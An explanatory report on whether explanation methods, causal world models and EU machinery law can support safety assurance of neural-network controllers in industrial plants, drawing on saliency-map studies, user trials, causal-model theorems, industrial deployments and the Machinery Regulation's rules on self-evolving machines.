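In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew new maps as they went. In a separate test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. This network did no better than guessing on new pictures, so a useful map of it should have looked very different from a map of a properly trained network.

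Gradient maps passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which works from the activity of one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps even after every weight had been randomized. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers had been randomized, its map still showed the outline of a bird but no longer matched the original map in which pixels counted for or against the answer. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradients by the picture itself.

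Some of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained network. A reviewer who sees a worker outlined on such a map may conclude that the network has recognised a person, even though the map would outline the worker whatever the network had learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort these results. In its test pictures, only one of several objects determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. The paper still accepts that a map which ignores the network is useless for explaining it. Engineers should therefore repeat the check on their own network and pictures, which takes little work. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

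Without a correct explanation to compare with, engineers tend to judge explanations by whether they make sense. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) compares two explanation methods on a neural fault detector and checks their results against the physical interpretation of each fault. This check can expose a bad network, but it is a risky way to choose an explanation method. If a network recognises a cooling fault from an unrelated flow meter, the accurate explanation will look wrong, and engineers who choose the method with the more sensible-looking explanation will miss the problem.

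### Developers looking for faults

In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. Their explanation method, LIME, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. It showed that the classifier was relying on the snow. The classifier would still have scored highly on a test set with the same bias.

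The same thing could happen with a camera that guards a press, if the training pictures showed people whenever an overhead lamp was on. A map that highlighted the lamp would give the developer a reason to test the network on new pictures taken with the lamp off. The map does not have to be reliable for this purpose, because the test will show whether the network depends on the lamp. If the map is wrong, the developer loses only an afternoon. It would be dangerous, however, to conclude from a set of sensible maps that the network has no fault.

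*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, gives some support for this use. The maps sometimes helped people, but often made no difference or did harm. Benefits were more common when the task focused on the AI, as a developer's does, than when it focused on the image.

Clause 9.6 also describes how a person can extract knowledge from the model and write it as conventional software. Suppose an explanation suggests that the reactor's network detects a runaway early by comparing the rise in pressure with the coolant flow. Engineers could check that idea against the chemistry, then program it as a rule and test it. It would not matter if the explanation had been wrong about the network, because the network would no longer be in the plant.

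A trial of this use should plant known faults in half of a large set of networks. One group of developers would receive explanations, and another would spend the same time and money on extra tests. Explanations would be worthwhile if they helped developers find more of the planted faults than extra tests did, without many more false alarms. Comparing them with developers who did no extra work would make explanations look better than they are.

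### Assessors judging a safety case

An assessor cannot treat an explanation merely as a lead, because someone has offered it as a reason to approve the system. Clause 8.3 of TR 5469 distinguishes explainability from transparency, which people often confuse. A system is explainable if it can express the important factors behind a result in a way people understand. It is transparent if the relevant people can get appropriate information about its internal processes. Printing all 4,801 weights would make the reactor's network more transparent but no more explainable, and the clause warns that too much transparency can cause confusion.

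The clause also warns that an account of a decision can be clear and coherent but "inaccurate or incomplete". The questions it sets out are whether explanations are correct, complete and reproducible, whether the intended recipient can understand them, and whether they are good enough for the confidence required. ISO/IEC (2025) has since published a separate specification on explainability, TS 6254, whose intended users include auditors who judge whether explanations are sufficient for safety.

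Clause 9.6 says that if AI became explainable enough, engineers could eventually assure it in much the same way as conventional software. For now, it says, demanding a sufficient explanation of every Class II system is impractical, though partial methods may help with verification and audits. Clause 9.5 bases the acceptable failure rate on the target for the whole system, and the size of the test set on that rate and the confidence required. Neither clause allows a developer to run fewer tests because the explanations look good.

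An explanation could reduce testing if it established that some condition does not matter. If the four kinds of clothing in the earlier example made no difference to a people-detecting camera, testers would need 256 combinations of conditions instead of 1,024. But maps that highlight body outlines in the tested pictures do not prove that grey overalls on a grey floor will be harmless. The engineers would have to prove or test that separately, using the explanation only to choose what to try. Even with a sensible map for every demand, they would still need 299 failure-free demands to show that a function is within the SIL 2 limit.

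Researchers could test whether explanations improve assessors' judgement by giving assessors safety cases for networks with known faults and for sound ones. Some safety cases would contain no explanations, some real ones, and some maps drawn from a network with random weights. If the random maps raised approval of faulty networks as much as the real explanations did, assessors would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than to its content. To show that they improve judgement, real explanations would have to reduce approval of faulty networks without causing assessors to reject many more sound ones.

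### Inspectors and operators

People who supervise a machine can make it less safe if they misunderstand it. Clause 8.2 of TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road, cannot see why an automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. A short explanation might have prevented that. The law may also require a machine to tell its operator what it will do and why, but experiments are needed to show whether this improves the operator's decisions.

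*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known factory experiment, run at a Siemens plant in Switzerland in 2021. Workers had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All of the workers saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of where the suspected defect was. The analysis covered 48 workers.

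The researchers ran a similar experiment online with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the success rates on sound and defective items.

| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
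| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory result is impressive, and the heatmaps did not slow the workers down. But the AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% and found 92.9% of the defects. Workers with heatmaps did only slightly better than that, while workers without them did much worse. Most of the benefit came from workers rejecting fewer of the AI's correct judgments. The AI made only five mistakes in the 200 pictures, so the figures for how often workers overruled it when it was wrong depend on very few cases.

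The program that Senoner and colleagues describe measured how closely each picture resembled pictures of faultless boards, so it was not an opaque network either. The heatmap showed where the differences were. A worker could compare the highlighted spot with a reference picture and see at once whether a part was missing. A reactor operator cannot check a prediction about the next ten minutes this way, because there is no reference picture to compare it with.

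The radiologists used a neural network with 121 layers. Heatmaps reduced their false alarms but did not help them find more lesions, and they overruled fewer of the network's mistakes. In a safety function, the equivalent result would be fewer needless shutdowns but no fewer dangerous failures.

Larger collections of studies suggest the average benefit is small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in the comparisons of AI advice with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, which would put the average person with explanations ahead of about 54% of people without them. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. Feature attributions, counterfactuals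 and examples did not differ significantly in how much they helped.

Averages can hide harm in cases where the AI is wrong. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five experiments on personnel selection with 1,403 students and human-resources employees. Wrong advice made decisions worse, and explanations did not prevent this. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* cites one study in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice, and another in which they reduced over-reliance. According to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, explanations can keep people focused on the AI's account of a problem, especially under time pressure. Asking people to form their own judgement before seeing the advice can help.

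An explanation may also be correct but useless to the person who receives it. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) describes a system that identifies a worker's chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main signs of fatigue. Its dashboard displays a fatigue score but gives no way to turn that score into an instruction, such as moving the worker to another station.

Trials in control rooms have not always measured what matters for safety. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested four groups, totalling 92 participants and mostly chemical-engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had AI support as well as prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. The design can show whether the AI helped, but not whether an explanation added anything to its advice. In the hardest scenario, with a flood of alarms and a reactor close to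 overheating, two groups without AI were compared, and the one with prioritised alarms made fewer errors.

Other studies measure how people feel about explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* reports that students saw a greater effect of AI on their work than experienced controllers did. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) adds text written by a language model to heatmaps like those at Siemens and measures perceived understanding and perceived trust, though greater trust is desirable only if the system is trustworthy.

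In the reactor's safety calculation, the trip is allowed to fail on one demand in 200 only because the operator acts on nine alarms out of ten. If explanations halved the operator's failures, the trip could be allowed to fail on one demand in 100. But an operator who relies on the neural controller's own explanation is no longer an independent layer of protection. If the controller caused the fault and its explanation persuaded the operator that all was well, the operator would fail exactly when the controller did. The trip could then be allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, which is beyond SIL 2.

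A decisive trial would put experienced plant operators in a simulator, some with AI advice alone and some with the same advice and an explanation. It would include wrong advice in rare, dangerous states and count dangerous errors separately from needless shutdowns. If each operator received wrong advice once, the trial would need about 200 operators per group to detect a fall from 20% to 10% in how often they accepted it. Amazu and colleagues had 23 per group. Giving each operator several such cases would reduce the number needed, but frequent AI mistakes would make operators more wary than they would be in ordinary work.

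### Investigators after an accident

Investigators have time to study a single event and can repeat it. Clause 8.3 of TR 5469 notes that explainable AI can help with analysis after an incident if someone has recorded the inputs. A frozen network will give the same output when it is rerun on those inputs. If the reactor overheated while one thermometer was stuck at 95 °C, investigators could replace that reading with the true temperature and see whether the network would have opened the coolant valve.

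A network that learns online makes this harder, because investigators also need the weights from the moment of the accident. Saving all 4,801 weights every second at four bytes each would take about 1.7 gigabytes a day. Saving weights this often is practical for this network but not for a large image model.

Rerunning the network on a different input gives stronger evidence than a saliency map because it shows directly what the network would have done. But it still leaves much of the cause unexplained. The network may have ignored the other thermometers because its training data contained no examples of stuck sensors, and the accident record would not show that. Investigators who have a neat explanation of the final output could stop before they look at the training data.

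Researchers could test explanation tools on simulated accidents whose causes they had planted, such as a missing type of training example, a wrong label or a failed sensor. Some investigators would have the tools, and others would have only the logs and the network. Each would name a cause and propose a repair. The researchers would then apply each repair and run new simulations with the same underlying cause but different details. A good explanation should lead to repairs that prevent accidents in the new simulations too.

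## Does a controller need an explicit causal model?

A network whose decisions cannot be explained may still have learned how the plant works. Critics doubt that this is enough. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) gives their argument that causal models stay reliable when surface patterns in the data change, because the underlying mechanisms stay the same. Defenders of neural networks reply that a network which has tried enough actions in enough conditions will have learned those mechanisms without anyone specifying them.

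A controller can work with very little causal information. The one in the simplified reactor, V = 0.5T, contains no equation for the vessel. Its coefficient only needs the right sign, so that the controller opens the coolant valve when the temperature rises.

But even the sign of an effect can depend on conditions. Cooling the vessel too much slows the reaction, so unreacted liquid accumulates and may later react all at once. A controller that had learned only that colder is safer could therefore cause a runaway reaction.

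### What the 2024 theorem proves

The control theory slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system comes from a 1970 paper by Conant and Ashby. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the paper's theorem is much weaker. It shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, and this response could be the same for every state.

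Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes near-optimal decisions after a large enough range of changes to that environment. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to reach a goal.

The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a network predicts whether a hot layer has formed in the reactor's liquid and scores a point for each correct prediction. When someone stops the stirrer, a hot layer forms 80% of the time, but the engineers do not know this figure. They specify in the network's input that they will stop the stirrer on a fraction q of occasions and remove any hot layer on the rest. The chance of a hot layer is then 0.8q. A perfect network outputs "no" when this is below one half and "yes" when it is above, so its output switches at q = 0.625. The engineers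 can use this switching point to calculate the unknown probability as 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

They can find the corresponding figure for a running stirrer in a similar way. If it is 10%, the stirrer must affect the hot layer. If instead heat made the stirrer's motor cut out, forcing the stirrer to stop or run would not change the chance of a hot layer. Ordinary records could show the same correlation in both cases.

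The engineers' estimate is less precise if the network is imperfect. If the network may lose up to 0.1 points per decision compared with a perfect one, the switch could come anywhere from q = 0.56 to q = 0.69, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small losses, the error in the model grows in proportion to the loss. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough for near-optimal decisions after such changes.

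The assumptions are demanding. The agent has to perform well after every local change to every relevant variable, such as forcing the stirrer to stop or shifting a temperature by five degrees. Its decisions must also leave the environment unchanged, a condition that a fault-diagnosis network can meet but a network that moves a valve can't. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to controllers. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

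The theorem partly supports both sides. Wide adaptation requires causal knowledge, but nobody has to write that knowledge down as equations. The theorem cannot guarantee that a particular network has acquired this knowledge. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. The simplified reactor's log, for example, does not determine the valve's true effect.

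### Agents with many goals

A later paper from the same group considers new goals instead of new conditions. The agent that Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study can observe the whole state of its environment and accepts sequences of instructions, such as "reach 90 °C, then 110 °C, then 100 °C". Suppose that, on sequences of up to n steps, its success rate falls short of the best possible by no more than a fraction δ. Its behaviour then determines the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

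√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with an even chance is at most 0.11. For a one-in-a-thousand event, it could be as much as 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability itself. The bound falls to a tenth of that probability only if the agent can handle sequences of about 222,000 steps. Richens and colleagues accept that a capable agent need not learn improbable transitions, which in a reactor include the start of a runaway.

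They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain such a model. The reactor's controller looks further ahead, but it has a single standing goal, so the theorem about many goals does not apply to it either. That theorem also requires fixed transition probabilities and a fully observed state. The reactor meets neither condition, because scale in the jacket changes the probabilities and no instrument measures the condition of the catalyst.

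An agent needs more causal knowledge to handle new conditions than to pursue new goals. Suppose the reactor's temperature and pressure always rise within the same time step. An agent could predict both and reach any target without knowing which one drives the other. If engineers then fitted a vent that acted directly only on the pressure, the agent would need to know this to predict whether the temperature would fall too.

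### Knowledge that an assessor cannot inspect

Richens and Everitt draw a hopeful conclusion for safety. If a controller is capable and robust enough, they write, "we can always extract an interpretable causal model" of the system it controls. But an assessor has to find out whether the controller is robust. The assessor could rely on the extracted model only after confirming that the controller makes good decisions after every possible change, and by then would hardly need the model.

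The method is also hard to apply to an ordinary controller. The reactor's network has no input that engineers could use to specify that they will stop the stirrer on 62.5% of occasions. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows that an agent's behaviour encodes a model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan.

The knowledge may also be patchy. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues against expecting an agent to model its environment accurately everywhere, and says certifiers should identify the transitions a task depends on and check those. A single badly learned transition can invalidate a worst-case guarantee while barely affecting average performance. At the reactor, the transitions to check would have to include the effect of the coolant valve at 125 °C with the stirrer stopped.

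An explicit equation can be wrong about that effect too. But an assessor can find the number in the equation, ask where it came from and compare it with a laboratory measurement. With the network, the assessor has to infer the number from the commands the network gives in many different states.

### Imitators that did worse with more information

Many learned controllers start by imitating an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) found that such a controller can perform worse when it receives more information, both in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings. Training only matches actions to observations, so the controller may rely on an input that accompanied the expert's action without causing it.

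Suppose the reactor's operators adjust the coolant valve once every 100 seconds on average. A network that receives the valve's last position can repeat it and match the operators in 99% of the recorded seconds. If that network controlled the plant, it would never move the valve. Without that input, the network would have to learn from the temperature, and it might control the reactor better even if it matched the records less closely.

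*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies this "copycat problem" and notes that de Haan and colleagues used simplified environments with an added misleading input. Their experiments therefore show that the effect can happen but give little evidence of how common it is. The effect also occurs when nobody has added a misleading input. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes earlier driving networks that received the car's speed and learned that a stopped car stays stopped.

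Researchers disagree about the explanation. Some blame feedback, in which an imitator's own errors lead it into situations that the expert never met. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* finds that, whatever the problem is called, nobody has shown that a fix for one instance of it works on another. The exception is repeatedly asking the expert what to do, which is a general but laborious remedy.

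The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) warns that more records of the same kind can make the problem worse. De Haan and colleagues propose learning policies that rely on different sets of inputs, then finding the right set by testing the policies or questioning the expert. The reactor's eight measurements give 256 possible sets. Testing bad policies on a live reactor would be dangerous, so engineers would need a simulator or an operator willing to answer many questions.

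Planning may offer some protection against misleading inputs. In *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022), an imitator that planned when making decisions withstood them much better than the other imitators tested.

Ordinary tests can miss the fault, as they would have with the wolf classifier that relied on snow. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup is always beside a bowl. The robot may use the bowl to locate the cup, which works until someone moves one without the other.

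### A cooling model that ignored its own controls

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar failure in industry. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the cooling company Trane, trained networks to predict a cooling plant's energy use from 50 measurements and 12 control actions. The historical data came from a controller with fixed rules that had made many of the same choices repeatedly. The networks often ignored the actions completely.

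The networks' prediction errors were still low, so the usual accuracy score did not reveal that they ignored actions. But the system was supposed to choose the action with the lowest predicted energy use, and it could not do that with these predictions.

Luo and colleagues used tests like those programmers write for code to detect the problem. In one test, they had each network predict how energy use would change if the chillers' temperature setpoint moved half a degree up or down from 42 °F. They compared the predictions with values they had worked out from engineering knowledge and past data. A design with separate sub-networks for different predictions agreed with the expected values much better than the standard design did. The team also came to prefer data from periods when the AI was in control, because that data covered a wider range of actions.

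Acting on the plant therefore supplied causal information that the old records lacked, as defenders of neural networks would expect. But the engineers noticed that the networks had not learned the effect of a setpoint only because they already knew roughly what that effect was. An assessor could use the same kind of test on any network that predicts the effects of actions, without reading its weights, but only for effects that somebody already understands.

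### Learned controllers in working plants

In early 2022, a learned controller ran part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, says the controller directly set valves on a distillation column. Operators at JSR, the plant's owner, had previously set these valves by hand because conventional controllers could not. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote and published without human review, reports that there were two valves.

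The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year in all. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa (2025) reported a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers jointly run the process that removes acid gases from natural gas.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a Google system that at first only advised operators, then took direct control of cooling in several data centres. Luo and colleagues adapted its method for a university's cooling plant and for a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

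| Site | Duration | Reported result | What the AI controlled | Conventional protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSR, later ENEOS Materials | 35 days, then almost a year in all | Product met its standards; 40% less steam than under manual control | Valves, directly | Existing interlocks and emergency shutdown |
| Fadhili gas plant | Not stated | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | The core gas-treatment process, directly | Safety functions of the existing control system |
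| Google data centres | About nine months | Cooling energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% | Cooling equipment, within narrowed limits | Local checks on commands, fixed rules as a fallback, human override |
| University and mixed-use building | Three months each | Energy savings of 9% and 13% | Setpoints and on/off commands | Safety checks in the building's control system, fixed rules as a fallback |

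All of these figures come from companies that built or used the systems. Luo and colleagues provide the best evidence because they alternated daily between the AI and Trane's fixed rules, which engineers had tuned beforehand. They discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Yokogawa's 40% figure is relative to earlier manual control, and the company's announcement doesn't describe any similar adjustments. The Fadhili results are preliminary.

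In the Yokogawa trials, the controller at JSR learned by trial and error in a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design information. The simulator is a causal model because it calculates what happens when someone moves a valve. The engineers' equations therefore shaped the network, even though they do not appear in it, so the trials do not show that a plant can do without an explicit causal model. An assessor can examine the simulator but cannot examine what the network learned from it.

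Luo and colleagues had no such simulator, so their networks learned from the plant itself and were retrained every day. Their work is a better test of learning without written equations, although fixed rules could always take over. Google's data-centre system also used networks to predict the results of possible actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because it may have been predictive control.

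Some of the trials included changes in conditions. Yokogawa says its controller coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C, and that the same model stayed in use after modifications to the plant during the shutdown. The model's continued use would be strong evidence if the modifications had altered how the column responds to its valves, but the company does not describe them. Luo and colleagues' system learned to compensate for some badly calibrated sensors.

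Even a perfect record over these periods is weak evidence about rare failures. If no dangerous failure occurred in the 840 hours of the first JSR trial, engineers can be 95% confident only that such failures happen less often than about once every 12 days. For an ordinary control system, designers may claim a rate as low as one dangerous failure every eleven years.

AI control became a standard function of Yokogawa's main control system on 19 November 2026, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), so it should now accumulate more operating hours. Le Fil IA reports that AI control runs in the same field controllers as the ordinary control loops, so a trip that guards against its errors would need separate equipment.

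### Comparisons with explicit causal models

None of these trials compared the network with a controller that has an explicit causal model. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) makes a similar comparison, but not on plant data. It compares models trained on matched data with and without a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. When the models could observe the whole environment, both kinds had the same error in unfamiliar conditions. The correct graph helped when part of the environment was hidden and when its layout changed.

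This result suggests that explicit structure could help at the reactor, where the catalyst's condition and the thickness of the scale are hidden. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) also reports better generalisation after adding a causal module to several predictive models, but those models work from images.

Fault diagnosis would be a more direct test for industry, but a score on recorded data can fail to measure what a causal model adds. For example, the simplified reactor could have either of two faults. In one, a warm feed adds a heat disturbance of 8. In the other, the disturbance is 6, but scale buildup has halved the valve's effect, so T = U − V.

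| Fault | Temperature above target | Extra valve opening | Temperature after adding one point to the valve command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm feed, clean jacket | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Smaller disturbance, scaled jacket | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

The two faults produce identical readings, so no method can distinguish them from those readings alone. The causal equations show which test would separate them and what each result would mean. Oshidele and Lin's 71.84% on the simulated chemical plant measures how often a system names the right fault, not whether it could choose such a test.

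A benchmark should give causal and purely predictive methods the same plant records and let both request small test movements. It should score them again after someone retunes the controller, because a method that learned the old slope between temperature and valve opening might report a fault in a healthy plant.

### A trial with deliberate changes to the plant

To settle the dispute over control, researchers could test three controllers on the same simulated plant and then on a pilot reactor. The first would learn to imitate operators from their records, the second would learn by acting in many varied simulations, and the third would choose commands using an explicit heat balance. The training simulations should use the same heat balance, so that the second and third controllers start from the same engineering knowledge.

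The testers would then make changes that none of the controllers had trained on. Some would alter only how often familiar disturbances occur, for example by adding more days with a warm feed. Others would alter the mechanisms, for example by halving the valve's effect, changing the catalyst or retuning a neighbouring control loop. Each controller should receive the same new measurements after a change, because an explicit causal model can also go out of date.

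Control would not require an explicit model if the network that learned by acting exceeded the temperature limit no more often than the explicit controller, even after the mechanisms changed. The critics would be right about the cases that matter most for safety if that network handled familiar disturbances but failed when the mechanisms changed. The imitator's results would show how much of any problem comes from learning by copying.

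The same trial could measure how much an explicit model helps assessors. Before each change, one group of assessors would study the heat balance and another would study the network's test results, and each group would predict whether its controller would exceed the limit. If the first group's predictions were much more accurate, the explicit model would be worth including in the safety case even if both controllers performed equally well.

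## Who may approve a network that changes?

An approval applies to a machine as it was when somebody examined it. If engineers later retrain the machine's neural network, or the network retrains itself, someone has to decide whether the approval still holds. From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will govern much of that decision in the European Union. It replaces a directive from 2006 and adds rules on machine learning.

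### When an outside body must assess the machine

Most manufacturers assess their own machines, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. For the six categories listed in Part A of Annex I, two of which involve machine learning, manufacturers need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to do this.

Point 5 covers safety components that use machine learning to keep people safe and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A safety component here is a device or program sold separately to perform a safety function. Point 6 covers machines with such a system built in, but only that system needs the outside assessment. For example, the notified body would examine how a robot detects people, but not how it grips a box.

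Article 25(2) lets the manufacturer choose between three procedures. In a type examination, the notified body checks the design documents and a sample, and the manufacturer then makes sure every unit matches. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and monitors the company's system for designing, making and testing its products. Unit verification, in which the notified body examines one particular machine, would suit a single custom-built plant.

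A type-examination certificate is valid for at most five years. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about any modification that may affect conformity, and the modification needs additional approval.

A stirred reactor could count as machinery because a motor drives its stirrer. But the Machinery Regulation does not apply to risks that a more specific EU law covers, and pressure-equipment law may well cover the risk of the vessel bursting. The regulation applies more clearly to robots and presses.

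### What a machine may learn

Annex III contains the safety requirements for all machinery. Section 1.2.1 requires manufacturers to set the limits of each safety function during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase.

A robot is still allowed to learn a faster route between two conveyors, but not to stop later when a person approaches. With conventional software, an engineer can lock the line of code that sets the stopping distance. In a neural network, the stopping distance may depend on weights that also affect the route, so the manufacturer would have to freeze all of them or enforce the distance in separate software.

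Sections 1.1.6 and 1.2.1 add several duties, most of them only for machines with self-evolving behaviour.

| Requirement | Machines covered | A possible way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Take no action beyond the defined task and movement space | Self-evolving | Conventional limits on position and speed |
| Record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for one year | Self-evolving, with safety software | A log of inputs, outputs and weights |
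| Allow people to correct the machine at all times | Self-evolving | An earlier, tested version that is ready to restore |
| Where relevant, tell operators what the machine will do and why | Self-evolving | A display of the next movement and its reason |
| Log interventions and uploaded versions of safety software for five years | All | A register of versions |

The five-year log covers versions that someone uploaded, so it may not include weights that a network learned by itself. Without those weights, the one-year record would be of little use, because nobody could reconstruct a decision. Saving the reactor network's weights every second for a year would take about 600 gigabytes.

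Both records are meant to show national authorities, on request, that the machine complies, so the requirement gives an injured worker no right to see them. The explanation of planned actions must be comprehensible, but the text does not mention accuracy, and post-hoc explanations can be clear but wrong.

### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

The Machinery Regulation does not define the phrase that triggers most of these duties. The phrase clearly covers a network that keeps learning after installation, but there is dispute over whether it also covers frozen networks, which are far more common.

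Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, takes the broad view that frozen networks count as well. It argues that their behaviour also emerged from learning, and that this makes them unpredictable even after the learning stops. Its examples include a frozen network that detects anomalies in manufacturing equipment. Intertek sells AI assurance services, so it would gain from this reading, which may still be correct.

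The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) reads the phrase narrowly in slides for a talk on the new rules, excluding systems that cannot learn or evolve and systems whose training is already complete.

Both sides can find support in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (version signed in June 2023). Recital 55 exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it in the usual sense, so it seems to meet the first condition but not the second.

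Recital 12 supports the narrow reading, because it describes machines that learn to perform new actions and become more autonomous. The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" also favours that reading, since a frozen network doesn't evolve and engineers decide when to retrain it. But Recital 54 supports the broad reading, because it justifies outside assessment by the dangers of data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a network can still have all four after training stops.

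How much depends on the answer varies from product to product.

| Network that detects people | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learns in use | Notified body | Notified body |
| Frozen, in a camera sold separately | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement |
| Frozen, built into a robot by its maker | Notified body for that system | The maker can normally assess it alone |

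Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. The camera is in the second row because Part B of Annex I has a separate entry for devices that detect people, whatever technology they use. According to the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), manufacturers of Part B products must have them assessed by an outside body if the standards are incomplete. The dispute therefore matters most in the last row, where a robot maker could install a frozen network that decides when to stop for a person, and no outside body would have to examine it.

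Official guidance has not settled the matter. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a regularly updated page from a safety-engineering software company, reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters of an official guide on 5 November 2026. One covers the five-year log. The four did not include the chapter on AI safety functions, because the editorial group had not fully approved the draft. Even the finished guide will not be binding. The Commission told the 2025 meeting that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

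Perhaps few manufacturers face this question yet. At the same meeting, the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that this might be because few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems. A manufacturer that does use one can avoid the legal risk by going to a notified body anyway.

According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), certificates already issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but the machines they cover must also meet any new requirements that apply. A notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers AI safety, cybersecurity or both.

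### What changed in July 2026

Until last summer, machines with high-risk AI were due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's general AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, ended most of this overlap by moving machinery to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by that section.

The Commission must instead add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. Either institution can block them. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

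In the meantime, a manufacturer can follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act and gain the same presumption of conformity. IBF Solutions reports that the first of these, on quality management, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. This standard covers how a company organises its work, so a manufacturer would still need other evidence that a particular network detects people reliably.

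The European Trade Union Confederation has opposed the EU's omnibus laws as deregulation at workers' expense. One loss in the case of machinery is Article 26 of the AI Act, which would have required employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The article will not apply to AI that is high-risk only because of its role in machinery, and the delegated acts need not reflect it. Other employment law may still require consultation.

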